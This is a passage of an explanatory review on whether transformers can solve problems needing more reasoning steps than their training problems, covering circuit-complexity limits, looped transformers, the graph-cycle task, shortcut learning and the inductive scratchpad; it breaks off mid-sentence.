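# Can transformers solve problems that need more reasoning steps than their training problems, and does variable compute at inference help?

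## What makes a problem harder, and how the test is run

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. Their training examples for any one kind of problem stop at some level of difficulty, such as sums of up to ten digits or puzzles that take up to five reasoning steps. Depth extrapolation means solving problems that need more successive reasoning steps than any training problem did. Researchers disagree about whether transformers can do this, what has to change if they can't, and whether it helps to let a model compute for longer at inference (when it answers, rather than when it trains). Most of the disagreement is about experiments, which are easy to misread without knowing roughly what the network computes and how people build the tests.

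### One pass through the network

The text first becomes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out what happens next. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding a vector for the token itself to a vector for its place in the sequence, the positional encoding. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer every position first takes a weighted average of information from other positions, an operation called attention. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on the score

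q_i · k_j / √d

where q_i is a "query" vector computed at position i, k_j is a "key" vector computed at position j, and d is their length. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. The whole trip, from input to one token, is a forward pass.

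The number of layers is constant because each layer has its own weights, which are fixed after training. A 12-layer network performs 12 rounds of attention on every input, however easy or hard. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it adds no layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes this as a fixed computational depth that sharply limits sequential tasks. More exactly, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, everything a fixed stack of layers can compute in one pass falls within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a graph probably lies outside that class, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) takes this as evidence that such a transformer cannot decide it directly. Nobody has proved that the problem lies outside TC⁰, since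 as of August 2026 it was still open whether TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

However, a transformer may need fewer layers than a problem has reasoning steps. Suppose each node in a chain first finds the node two links ahead, then uses that node's result to find the one four ahead, and then the one eight ahead. This covers eight links in three rounds. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that, if a standard conjecture about parallel computation holds, networks that are not too wide need a number of layers that grows at least as fast as log k to follow k links. So 12 steps may not need 12 layers, and a model that fails at 12 steps may have enough layers but have learned the wrong method.

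*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares the two main ways to get more sequential computation out of the same weights. One is to write out steps. A language model appends each token it produces to its input and runs the whole network again, so each pass can build on any intermediate results the earlier tokens record. Such a record is called a scratchpad, or a chain of thought when it is in ordinary language. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with an idealised form of attention, and a number of written tokens that grows polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. With only logarithmically many tokens, transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰.

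The other way is to loop. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its hidden state, meaning the vectors inside the network, and writes nothing in between. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, give the update as

h(r+1) = f(h(r)), for r = 0, …, R − 1

where h is the hidden state, f is the shared block and R is the loop count. Four layers looped eight times do as many rounds of work as 32 layers, with the weights of four. And because the weights are shared, anyone can raise R after training, which an ordinary stack does not allow. Simply making the network wider is a poor substitute: according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a fixed-depth transformer whose width grows polynomially with the input still remains in TC⁰. All these theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute. Whether training finds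 that setting is a separate matter, and it is the one the experiments address.

### Longer, deeper or merely new

A problem's reasoning steps are the inferences that must be made one after another to reach the answer. *Critical Thinking* (2025) defines a formal counterpart, the minimum number of sequential state transitions needed to solve the task, and distinguishes it from the number of possible states. Any such count depends on what counts as one step, as *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) points out. For example, multiplying two numbers could be one step or twenty. Comparisons of "depth" are therefore safest within a single task, using the same definition of a step.

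A tester can lengthen the input without adding reasoning steps. In one of the tests in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), each problem consists of two facts and one rule, and padding stretches the text from about 250 tokens to about 3,000 without changing the inference required. Length alone hurts performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five language models fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew, even where the models could retrieve every relevant fact. Length generalisation is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training.

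A tester can also make a problem require more steps without enlarging the input, for example by moving the start and exit of a maze further apart on a fixed grid.

The tester can also ask for a new combination of known facts. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", a model must combine two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was Lennon's spouse. Kohli and colleagues taught models a set of invented facts, left 5% of them out of all two-step training questions, and then asked two-step questions built from that 5%. The length and the number of steps stayed the same. A new combination alone can be enough to make a model fail. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used two operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other shifts the letters' positions. After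 training on three of the four ordered pairs of operations, the model got 0.01% of problems on the fourth pair fully right, compared with 100% when the test pairs matched the training pairs.

Many popular tests change two of these things at once. Longer addition problems, for example, have more digits to read and more carries to perform. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a task where five entities each hold a coloured ball and a series of swaps moves the balls around. Each extra swap adds one step and one token of input. They trained on 2 to 10 swaps and tested on 11 to 19. A small looped transformer with no positional encoding got 90.6% of the longer problems right, while the same network with a standard positional encoding got 18.0%. Both versions faced the same number of steps, so the difference must come from how the network marks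 positions in inputs longer than those it was trained on. Testing only the version with the encoding might well have led researchers to conclude that looped transformers cannot take extra steps.

Training that helps a model with deeper problems can make it worse at longer ones. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a transformer for bracketed expressions that failed at two or more levels of nesting. Extra training on deep nesting extended its range to seven levels, but its accuracy on expressions 100 symbols long dropped to about 74.5%. A single score for "harder problems" would have hidden this difference.

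Some tests separate these factors. *COGITAO* (2025), an image benchmark that applies simple transformations to objects on a grid, separately tests unseen pairs of familiar transformations, chains of three transformations after training on at most two, and larger grids. Kohli and colleagues also distinguish depth extrapolation from length generalisation, but their questions name one relation per step, so each extra step still adds a token to the question.

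### The cycle task

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task whose steps are easy to count and hard to skip. The model is given a shuffled list of edges (arrows from one node to another), then asked whether a path leads from one particular node to another. In half the problems, the arrows form a single cycle through all 2n nodes, with the two queried nodes n arrows apart, so the answer is 1 (yes). In the other half, they form two separate cycles of n nodes, with one queried node in each, so the answer is 0 (no).

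Their six-node example is

`a>x; n>y; q>a; t>n; y>t; x>q; a?t`

Start at a. The first entry leads to x. The arrow out of x is at the far end of the list and leads to q, and the arrow out of q leads back to a. The walk has closed without meeting t, so the answer is 0. (The other three nodes form their own cycle, from n to y to t and back.) Now compare a list in which a path does exist:

`t>n; a>x; y>a; q>t; n>y; x>q; a?t`

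Here the walk goes from a to x to q to t, and the answer is 1. Either way it takes three steps, and anyone following the arrows needs the result of the second step to look up the third.

Counting arrows can't distinguish the two kinds of graph, because both have six arrows and every node has exactly one arrow in and one arrow out. Abbe and colleagues show that any n − 1 of the arrows look statistically the same in both cases, so two of these six arrows give no information about the answer. When they instead placed 24 arrows at random among 24 nodes, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training iterations, apparently because well-connected nodes are more likely to have a path between them. A pattern like this, which gives right answers on the training problems without the reasoning, is called a shortcut.

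The obvious way to make the task harder is to add nodes, but that lengthens the list as well. Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Sketch*, do add nodes in their image version of the task, while their maze test keeps the maze the same size. Abbe and colleagues found a way to hold the text version at 24 nodes and 24 arrows throughout:

| | Path exists | No path exists | Steps to follow |
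|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One cycle of 24, queried nodes 6 apart | Cycles of 6 and 18, starting node in the cycle of 6 | 6 |
| Testing | One cycle of 24, queried nodes 12 apart | Two cycles of 12 | 12 |

The path to follow is twice as long in testing as in training, but the input has the same number of tokens. A model that writes out its walk has to write about twice as much in testing, so the split separates the number of steps from the length of the input, but not from the length of the model's output.

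### Reading the scores

Test problems from the same range of difficulty as the training problems are in-distribution (ID). Problems outside that range are out-of-distribution (OOD), which here mostly means they need more steps. In the 24-node split, ID problems take 6 steps and OOD problems take 12.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing chance, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. In the cycle task, chance is 50% because the two answers are equally common, but it can differ for other yes-or-no questions. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models to judge logical statements true or false, then tested them on statements with longer proofs, where the share of true statements could be very different. They define chance as the accuracy of guessing "true" and "false" in the same proportions as in the training data. If 90% of the training statements but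 only 10% of the test statements were true, chance would be 18%, so a score of 50% would be well above chance.

Exact-match scoring counts an answer with several parts as right only if every part is right. In the ball-swapping task, a guess at one entity's colour succeeds 20% of the time, but a guess at the whole arrangement succeeds once in 120. On 20 to 40 swaps, Jung and colleagues' small looped model scored 4.6% by exact match and 36.1% by individual colour, so it retained a little more ability than the exact-match score alone suggests. Exact-match scores also fall as answers get longer, even if accuracy on each part stays the same. A model that gets each digit of a sum right 99% of the time, independently, would get about 82% of 20-digit answers right and about 55% of 60-digit ones.

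Perfect ID accuracy is weak evidence about OOD accuracy. In the cycle task, a rule that follows exactly six arrows and answers 1 if it lands on the target and 0 otherwise is right on every training problem. On the 12-step problems, six arrows never reach the target, so the rule always answers 0 and scores 50%. More 6-step problems, however many, would not expose the fault. Trained networks behave similarly. Abbe and colleagues trained one that wrote out its walk, and it was perfect at 6 steps but failed at 12. In the swap task, an ordinary seven-layer transformer and the small looped one both scored 100% on held-out problems of 2 to 10 swaps, but on problems of 11 to 19 swaps the ordinary one scored 28.1% and the looped one 90.6%.

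One successful training run is weak evidence that a design works on longer problems, because runs of the same design can differ widely. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, with one loop per digit. Runs that did about equally well in that range varied on longer numbers with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, even with the best loop count chosen afterwards for each problem. The researchers trace the instability to another pair of quantities that rise together in the training data, input length and number of loops.

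### More compute, or compute that fits the problem

Adaptive compute means using a different amount of compute for each problem, perhaps 6 loops for a 6-step walk and 12 for a 12-step one. Raising the loop count from 8 to 20 for every problem adds compute but isn't adaptive. An adaptive model needs a halting rule, fixed or learned, that decides when it stops iterating. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let networks learn how many steps to take before each output and reported dramatic gains on synthetic problems. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that a simpler network that took the same number of extra steps on every input did just as well on the tasks they studied. An experiment therefore needs a baseline of this kind to show that a gain comes from adaptivity.

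There is still a reasonable case for adapting compute to difficulty. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a uniform allowance gives easy questions more compute than they need and hard ones too little, so moving compute between them can raise overall accuracy without using more compute. This requires estimating difficulty, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that with poor estimates a system may spend too long on easy inputs and stop too early on difficult ones. Some experiments avoid estimation by setting compute from a known difficulty. Jung and colleagues set the loop count equal to the number of swaps, in both training and testing. That is a fair test of whether a loop can use the right count, but it doesn't show whether a model could find that count itself.

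There are four competing views of the problem. The first is that transformers learn shortcuts that work on reasoning chains as long as those in training but fail on longer ones. The second is that a model should learn a single step and repeat it, computing each new state from only the question and the current state (a Markovian process). The third is that the repetition should happen inside the network, as a loop over its hidden state, so that the model can run more loops on harder problems. The fourth is that the ordinary transformer is enough if it is trained better.

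## The view that transformers learn shortcuts that fail on longer chains

A transformer can get every problem of training length right by using a shortcut instead of working through the reasoning steps. On this view, transformers usually do this, and the shortcut fails on longer problems. The strong version of the view is that transformers can't learn to chain steps at all, whatever data they train on. The weak version is that whatever they learn, even a correct method, works only over roughly the range of lengths in the training data. People easily confuse the two because a model that does well up to some length and badly beyond it fits both.

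### Failures on longer problems, 2020 to 2024

In an early test, *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) gave small transformers problems about family relations. For example, if Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and Florence is Gregorio's sister, how is Florence related to Betty? The first step is to infer that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, and the second is to infer that Florence is Betty's granddaughter. A problem at level k has k facts and takes k − 1 steps. The researchers trained the models on levels 2, 4 and 6 and tested them on every level from 2 to 10.

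When the facts were written in simple, uniform sentences, most of the models coped with levels 3 and 5, which the training data had skipped, but all the models had difficulty at level 7 and above. Unfamiliar content is unlikely to be the cause, because every fact in the test problems had also appeared in training, as had 54% of the individual inference steps at level 5 and 57% of those at level 8.

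But part of the failure comes from the text getting longer with each level. In another test, the researchers supplied the correct proof with the question, so the model only had to copy the answer. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew. Copying takes no reasoning about families, so part of the difficulty must be finding information at unfamiliar positions in a long text. Having the models write their own proofs also helped little. They had difficulty producing valid proofs at any level missing from the training data, even levels 3 and 5, and on simple sentences, models that skipped the proof tended to answer best.

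Much larger models got further on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil and colleagues (2022) started with models of up to 128 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that had already been trained on large amounts of text. They combined fine-tuning (further training on the task itself) with scratchpads and worked examples in the prompt. Abbe and colleagues, in a comparison of methods, report that this approach reached 20 bits with at least 80% accuracy after training on 8. Although this is well beyond the training length, a model that had learned to update a running total one bit at a time would have no particular reason to fail near 20.

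*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a number-picking task. In a logic grid puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out which person lives in which house with which pet. In the number-picking task, the solver picks numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking any two that are next to each other. The researchers drew each solution as a graph of intermediate results. The graph's depth is its longest chain of dependent results, and its width roughly measures how many results a solver must keep in mind at once.

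Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles, all below a certain size. In all three tasks, it became nearly perfect on new problems within that size but failed on wider or deeper ones. The same happened when the training examples spelled out every intermediate step. The researchers also continued two multiplication runs long after accuracy within the range had levelled off, in case the model learned the general method late. These runs cost $50,000 and $40,000, and neither improved accuracy on larger problems.

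The model's written steps contained at least one error in 82.3% of its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from the training data. It therefore probably didn't rely on those steps to get the answers. Dziri and colleagues also found that the partial calculations behind a problem occurred more often in the training data when the model solved the problem than when it didn't. They conclude that the model matches pieces of a new problem to pieces it has seen. Their evidence for this is a correlation, since they had no access to the network's internals.

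The GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026, which learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The experiment's more lasting finding is that, after exhaustive training, the model was nearly perfect inside the training range and failed just outside it.

*Faith and Fate* also contains a general argument that long chains must go wrong. Suppose a solver makes a mistake at each step with probability ε and, once wrong, gets back to the right value by luck with probability at most c. Let s(n) be the probability of being right after n steps. Then

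s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) · s(n−1) + c · (1 − s(n−1))

because the solver was either right and stayed right, or wrong and recovered. As n grows, this upper limit falls towards c / (c + ε), which is close to zero if lucky recoveries are rare. With ε = 1% and no recoveries, the solver is right 89% of the time after 12 steps and 37% after 100.

The argument is sound, but it applies to any solver that makes mistakes and doesn't check its work, including a person. Compounding errors would also make accuracy decline gradually, while several of these experiments found a more abrupt drop. The cycle-task network that wrote out its walk was perfect at 6 steps, so its error rate per step must have been tiny, and compounding errors alone can't explain why it failed at 12.

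### A network that learned to search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) reports evidence against the strong version of the view, although its title seems to support it. Saparov and colleagues gave small networks a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and asked for the next node on a path between them. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how far the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

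Graphs generated at random almost always have a lookahead of 1 or 2. A network trained on them did badly at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included a few such problems. The researchers then built a training set in which every lookahead was equally common and the obvious heuristics didn't work. A six-layer network trained on this set became almost perfect at lookaheads up to 20, the largest that fit in its input. So a transformer can learn to chain steps, and the first network failed because of its training data.

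To find out how it did so, they altered attention weights one at a time and traced which ones affected the answer. For each node, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges that set with the set for a node at its outer edge, so the distance covered can double with each layer. This is a correct, fast algorithm rather than a cheat.

Even so, a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger. It had enough layers to go further, since six doublings could in principle cover 64 nodes. According to Saparov and colleagues, it failed because it often merged smaller sets than it could have, as training had never required more. This is probably the best case for the weak version of the view, because the training range limited the network even though it had learned the right method.

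They also report that larger graphs made the task harder to learn, and that larger networks didn't fix this. When they kept the network's size fixed, fewer of the 14 random starting points led to a working solution as the graphs grew. A network with only three layers could learn the task when allowed to write out a depth-first search (follow one branch to its end, then back up and try another), but larger graphs still caused difficulty. These networks are tiny, most with a hidden size of 16, and the researchers leave open the possibility that much larger models might learn to search.

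### Nested logic and syllogisms

*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, from 2025, uses logical expressions with brackets inside brackets, where a solver has to work out the innermost clause before the one around it. General-purpose language models struggled with highly nested expressions despite fine-tuning, long chains of thought and attempts at self-correction, and small errors spread outward through the nesting. Among models trained from scratch on expressions of limited depth, the large ones given a lot of data showed "mild signs of depth extrapolation". They failed less severely than earlier work would suggest, but they still missed compact solutions that would have worked at every depth.

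Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base and the larger GPT-4o-mini on syllogisms, which are chains such as "all a are b, all b are c, all c are d". They replaced the terms with invented words so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. In one task the model had to pick, from about 40 statements, exactly the premises that prove a conclusion. In the other it had to find a statement that leads to a contradiction if the conclusion is false. For each type of syllogism, they removed either the five longest or the five shortest chain lengths from training, then tested the models on those lengths.

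| Task and model | Longest chains, included in training | Longest chains, left out | Shortest chains, included in training | Shortest chains, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking premises, FLAN-T5 | 79% | 80% | 99% | 84% |
| Picking premises, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| Finding a contradiction, FLAN-T5 | 76% | 71% | 99% | 67% |
| Finding a contradiction, GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 86% | 98% | 85% |

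Leaving long chains out of training lowered scores by at most five percentage points. Long chains were hard whether or not the model had trained on them, so anyone who tested only the models trained without them would have wrongly blamed the missing examples. The differences are also small compared with the variation between sets of statements, which had a standard deviation of about 15 points or more on long chains. The scores come from the best of two or three runs.

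Leaving out the short chains lowered scores by between 13 and 32 points. The shortcut view usually predicts the reverse, but the result also counts against the idea that these models follow a chain link by link, since a model that can follow ten links that way should be able to follow two. Some of the errors are minor. GPT-4o-mini often added premises that it didn't need, and counting those answers as correct raises its score on short chains by about 9 points. Even so, the shortcut view may have to be broadened from failures on longer chains to failures outside the training range in either direction.

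### Whether the network has too few layers

One explanation for these failures is that a fixed stack of layers can't perform enough sequential steps. If the usual conjectures about TC⁰ hold, then for any given transformer there are graphs on which it can't decide in one pass whether a path exists. But the required depth grows slowly. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites a result that a logarithmic number of layers is both necessary and sufficient. If each round doubles the path length covered, a path of 12 steps needs about 4 rounds and a path of 1,000 needs about 10.

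Writing out steps raises the limit by an amount that depends on how many steps the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, by writing t tokens.

If the number of scratchpad tokens grows only like log n, the transformer stays within TC⁰. With a fixed alphabet, there are only polynomially many scratchpads of that length, so a shallow circuit could check all of them in parallel instead of generating one sequentially.

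If the number of tokens grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Such a machine can track five coloured balls through a series of swaps, using one state for each of the 120 arrangements. With about n² tokens, the transformer can decide whether a path joins two nodes in a directed graph. The constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation. The claims that plain transformers can't do these things depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

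However, few of the failures described above happened near these limits. Six layers were enough for a lookahead of 20, so a six-layer network that fails at 13 steps must have some other problem. A model that writes down its walk through a graph only needs to look up one arrow at a time, but the one trained on 6 steps still failed at 12. The shortcut view is right that a single pass can't answer very long problems, because conditional mathematical results about circuit depth rule it out. But circuit depth doesn't explain why a network that is perfect at one modest length fails at another.

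### What training is likely to find

At least for these small experiments, the better explanation is that a network may be able to represent the right method but never learn it, because training finds an easier one first.

The random-graph experiment by Abbe and colleagues is a clear case of a transformer learning a shortcut. In half the problems, a path of 1 to 4 steps led from one queried node to the other. The transformer scored 100% on these connected pairs and about 60% on the unconnected ones, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. So it answered "connected" by default, which leaves open how it recognised the unconnected pairs it got right.

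The network seems to have relied on the two queried nodes and little else. If no arrow leaves the starting node, or none arrives at the target, there can't be a path between them. A rule that answers "not connected" in those cases and "connected" otherwise scores about 82% without following any arrows. Nearly all the cases in which the network answered "not connected" met one of these two conditions.

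They then tested the same network on graphs made only of cycles, where every node has one arrow in and one arrow out. It answered "connected" every time and scored 50%. The paths were 2, 3 or 4 steps long, no longer than in training, so the shortcut failed even at those lengths once the correlation it relied on was gone. An experimenter who tested only longer paths could easily have attributed the failure to length.

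Abbe and colleagues propose a measure of how hard it is to get a first foothold on a task, which they call the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the token histogram, carry information about the answer. (The histogram is the count of how often each token occurs.) More formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k input positions satisfies

I(X[S], P ; Y) ≥ 1 / n^c for some constant c

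Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P for the histogram, Y for the answer and n for the input length. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other. The threshold is deliberately low, so even a faint correlation counts as long as it shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in n.

Parity shows why the definition includes the histogram. If the answer depends on all the bits, the number of 1s determines it, so no individual position needs to be checked. If the answer depends on k particular bits out of at least 2k, the histogram doesn't help, and knowing any k − 1 of those bits leaves both answers equally likely, so the globality degree is k.

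In the cycle task, any n − 1 arrows carry no information about whether the two queried nodes are connected. Following the arrows from both queried nodes at the same pace gives two lanes of n nodes, and n stages at which both walks move forward by one arrow. If the graph is two separate cycles, each lane ends where it began. If it is one large cycle, each lane ends at the start of the other, so the lanes cross once, at the last stage. Because the node names are random, swapping the lanes from some point onwards gives an equally likely graph in which the crossing comes at an earlier stage. With only n − 1 arrows visible, both arrows are hidden in at least one of the n stages, and the visible arrows look the same whether or not the lanes cross there.

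In the six-node example, where n = 3, two arrows can cover at most two of the three stages. For n = 12, a network that attends to 11 arrows has learned nothing about the answer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in whatever direction slightly reduces the error, but here no partial solution reduces it. A network with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task at n = 7 within 100,000 training iterations, even though each iteration used 512 new problems.

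Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing on a task only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows, and that whenever it does stay constant, the transformer can. They prove a part of this, for a variant of the cycle task. The graph is either one cycle of length 3n, with probability 2/3, or three cycles of length n, and the question is whether three marked nodes share a cycle. The other nodes carry labels that reveal their distance from the nearest marked node behind them but not which marked node that is. The theorem states that a transformer trained on this task won't beat the trivial accuracy by even an inverse-polynomial margin, under these assumptions:

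- The network has polynomial size, random initial weights, random positional encodings, and attention that runs in both directions.
- Training uses gradient descent on the exact average over all problems, with a differentiable loss, a polynomial number of steps, and limits on the size and precision of the updates.

The proof uses many relabelled versions of the task with the same distribution of inputs. Two versions picked at random have nearly uncorrelated answers, so no single function can correlate much with a randomly picked version, and the gradient carries almost no information about which version is the real one. A similar theorem applies to a network that can write a scratchpad but gets no guidance about what to write in it.

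The theorem assumes random initial weights, so it doesn't cover a pre-trained large language model that learns to reason through reinforcement learning. The researchers also point out that one-directional attention or a helpful positional encoding could make some of these tasks learnable. In their own experiments, including easier problems in the training data helped the network learn harder ones. When they mixed problems of sizes 2 to 7, the network learned them in order of size and began to make progress on size 7 within 30,000 iterations.

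This theorem also doesn't directly support the view, because globality concerns whether a network can learn problems of the size it trains on, not whether it can solve 12-step problems after training on 6-step ones. A scratchpad that records the walk lowers the globality degree of the cycle task to 3, and the network then learns the task easily but still fails to extrapolate. That failure needs a different explanation, probably that every training walk had exactly six steps, so stopping after six always worked. Abbe and colleagues respond with an "inductive scratchpad", which restricts what the network can see of its earlier steps.

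### Rule-chaining models that did better

The most serious evidence against the view comes from *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). Clark, Tafjord and Richardson gave RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer, a list of facts and rules in plain English and asked whether a statement was true. For example, it takes two steps to conclude that Bob is green if Bob is big, big people are rough, and rough people are green. They called the trained models RuleTakers. One trained on questions that needed up to three steps scored 97.6% on questions that needed five.

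This test separates the number of steps from the amount of text better than the family-relations test does. The researchers drew questions of every depth from the same list of facts and rules, so a five-step question comes with no more text than a one-step question. Extra steps alone did not make this model fail, even though it wrote out no intermediate steps.

How much it had learned depended heavily on the training range:

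| Trained on questions of up to | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps (looking up stated facts) | 20.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| 1 step | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 steps | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 steps | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 steps | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The low scores are worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Clark and colleagues explain that the model trained only on lookup treats every unstated fact as false, while most of the facts in the deeper questions can be proved. If that habit gets 11.2% on five-step questions, treating every unstated fact as true would get nearly 89% without any chaining. This can't fully explain the high scores, because the model trained on three steps scored 98.9% on the full test set, which includes many statements that can't be proved. But the five-step score alone overstates how much reasoning the model must have done.

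Other tests by the same researchers support the same conclusion. They deleted a sentence that a proof depended on, which should turn a true statement false. The model's answer changed 81% of the time, while a real theorem prover's would have changed every time. They also had people reword the facts and rules. On reworded four-step questions, the model trained on up to five steps scored 25.4%, compared with 99.2% on the original wording. A model that also trained on reworded examples scored 90.1%, so the task was learnable, but the original model had relied on the phrasing.

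Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021), in *RULEBERT*, extended the idea to rules that hold only with some probability, such as "people with a child in common are married", with a confidence of 0.7. Their results look like another partial success. On five-step chains, a model trained on up to three steps had an F1 score of 0.703, and one trained on up to four had 0.785. (F1 combines how many of a model's positive answers are right with how many of the true positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

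This is weak evidence. The model trained on five-step chains did slightly worse than the one trained on four, at 0.744. All three did better on five-step chains than on four-step ones, which is odd if the score measures the difficulty of chaining. A model that had never trained on chaining scored 0.552, ahead of the models trained on one or two steps. Saeed and colleagues attribute that to the labels, because a long chain of uncertain rules often ends in a low probability, which makes the correct answer "false", and a model that can't chain at all also outputs "false".

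RuleTaker is therefore the stronger counterexample, and together with the search experiment it refutes the claim that transformers can't learn to chain steps. The claim that larger models won't help is also in doubt, because the evidence for it comes mostly from very small networks. The weak version of the view holds up best. A model can be nearly perfect within the training range by using a node-counting trick, by habitually answering "false", or by running a correct algorithm that fails two steps beyond that range, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

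When models solved longer problems than they were trained on, the increase was usually small: from 3 steps to 5 in RuleTaker, from 12 to 14 in search, and from 8 bits to 20 in parity. The RuleTaker test stopped at 5 steps, so it didn't show where that model would have failed.

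## The view that a model should learn one step and repeat it

If a model fails at 12 steps because every walk in its training data had exactly six, one remedy is to train it on single steps, so that it doesn't learn a fixed number of steps. A harder problem then only requires the model to repeat a familiar step more times.

This view holds that a model should generate one step at a time and should be given only the current state, because a correct next step doesn't depend on anything earlier. Experiments can test these two ideas separately.

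### Written steps with a fixed length

The ordinary scratchpad that Abbe and colleagues used for the cycle task writes out a search from the first queried node. For the six-node graph in which a leads back to itself, the model writes `a>x>q>a;0`. Each new node depends only on the previous node and one entry in the question's list. But the network can attend to the whole walk so far, and it can tell from a node's position in the output how many steps came before it. A network trained only on 6-step walks can therefore use position to decide when to give its answer, instead of checking whether it has reached the target or returned to the start.

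Zhao and colleagues saw the same rigidity in much larger pre-trained models. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on chains of exactly two letter operations, with the intermediate result written out. Both models got every two-step problem right. On three-step problems they scored 0% and 0.26%, and on one-step problems both scored 0%.

The one-step failure is more revealing because a single operation would be easier for a model that had learned the two separately. In one example, a model trained to shift each letter 13 places along the alphabet twice had to do it only once, to the letters AABD. The right answer is NNOQ. The model wrote NOAZNNOQ as its working and then answered AABD, which is the right answer to the two-step problem because two shifts of 13 return every letter to where it began. Zhao and colleagues describe the trained number of steps as a "hard template".

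This is an extreme test, because a model trained on a single chain length never sees the length vary. When the researchers mixed chain lengths in the training data, accuracy at each length rose and fell with that length's share of the data.

### The inductive scratchpad

Abbe and colleagues' remedy, the inductive scratchpad, applies to any task that a solver can write as

s[1] = g(Q, ∅), and s[k] = g(Q, s[k−1]) for every later step

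where Q is the question, s[k] is the state after k steps, ∅ means that there is no earlier state, and g is the function that the network has to learn. The step number k is not an input to g, so the process is Markovian. The researchers enforce this with changes to the data and the attention pattern, and leave the transformer's architecture alone.

The method adds two special tokens to the vocabulary. One marks the end of the question and the start of the states, and the other separates one state from the next. The question remains available throughout, so the states needn't repeat it. While the network writes a new state, an attention mask blocks all earlier states except the latest. The method also renumbers positions so that the latest state always appears to come directly after the question. As a result, the twelfth transition has the same layout as the second.

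For training, they split each worked solution into single transitions. A solution with three states becomes three examples: the question alone leads to s[1], the question with s[1] leads to s[2], and the question with s[2] leads to s[3]. The loss covers only the new state in each example, so every state counts once. A more efficient version packs the examples into one sequence and includes most states twice, once as an output and once as the input to the next transition.

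The duplication keeps information from s[1] out of the step that writes s[3]. The network attends to s[1] when it first writes s[2], so the hidden vectors it computes for s[2] contain information from s[1]. If it reused those vectors to write s[3], it would have access to that information. The same problem arises at inference, where language models normally store and reuse such vectors to save computation. The model has to recompute the vectors for each state once that state is complete, or keep a second set.

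The model stops by writing an end token as part of its last state, so g also decides when to stop. In the six-node example, the question is

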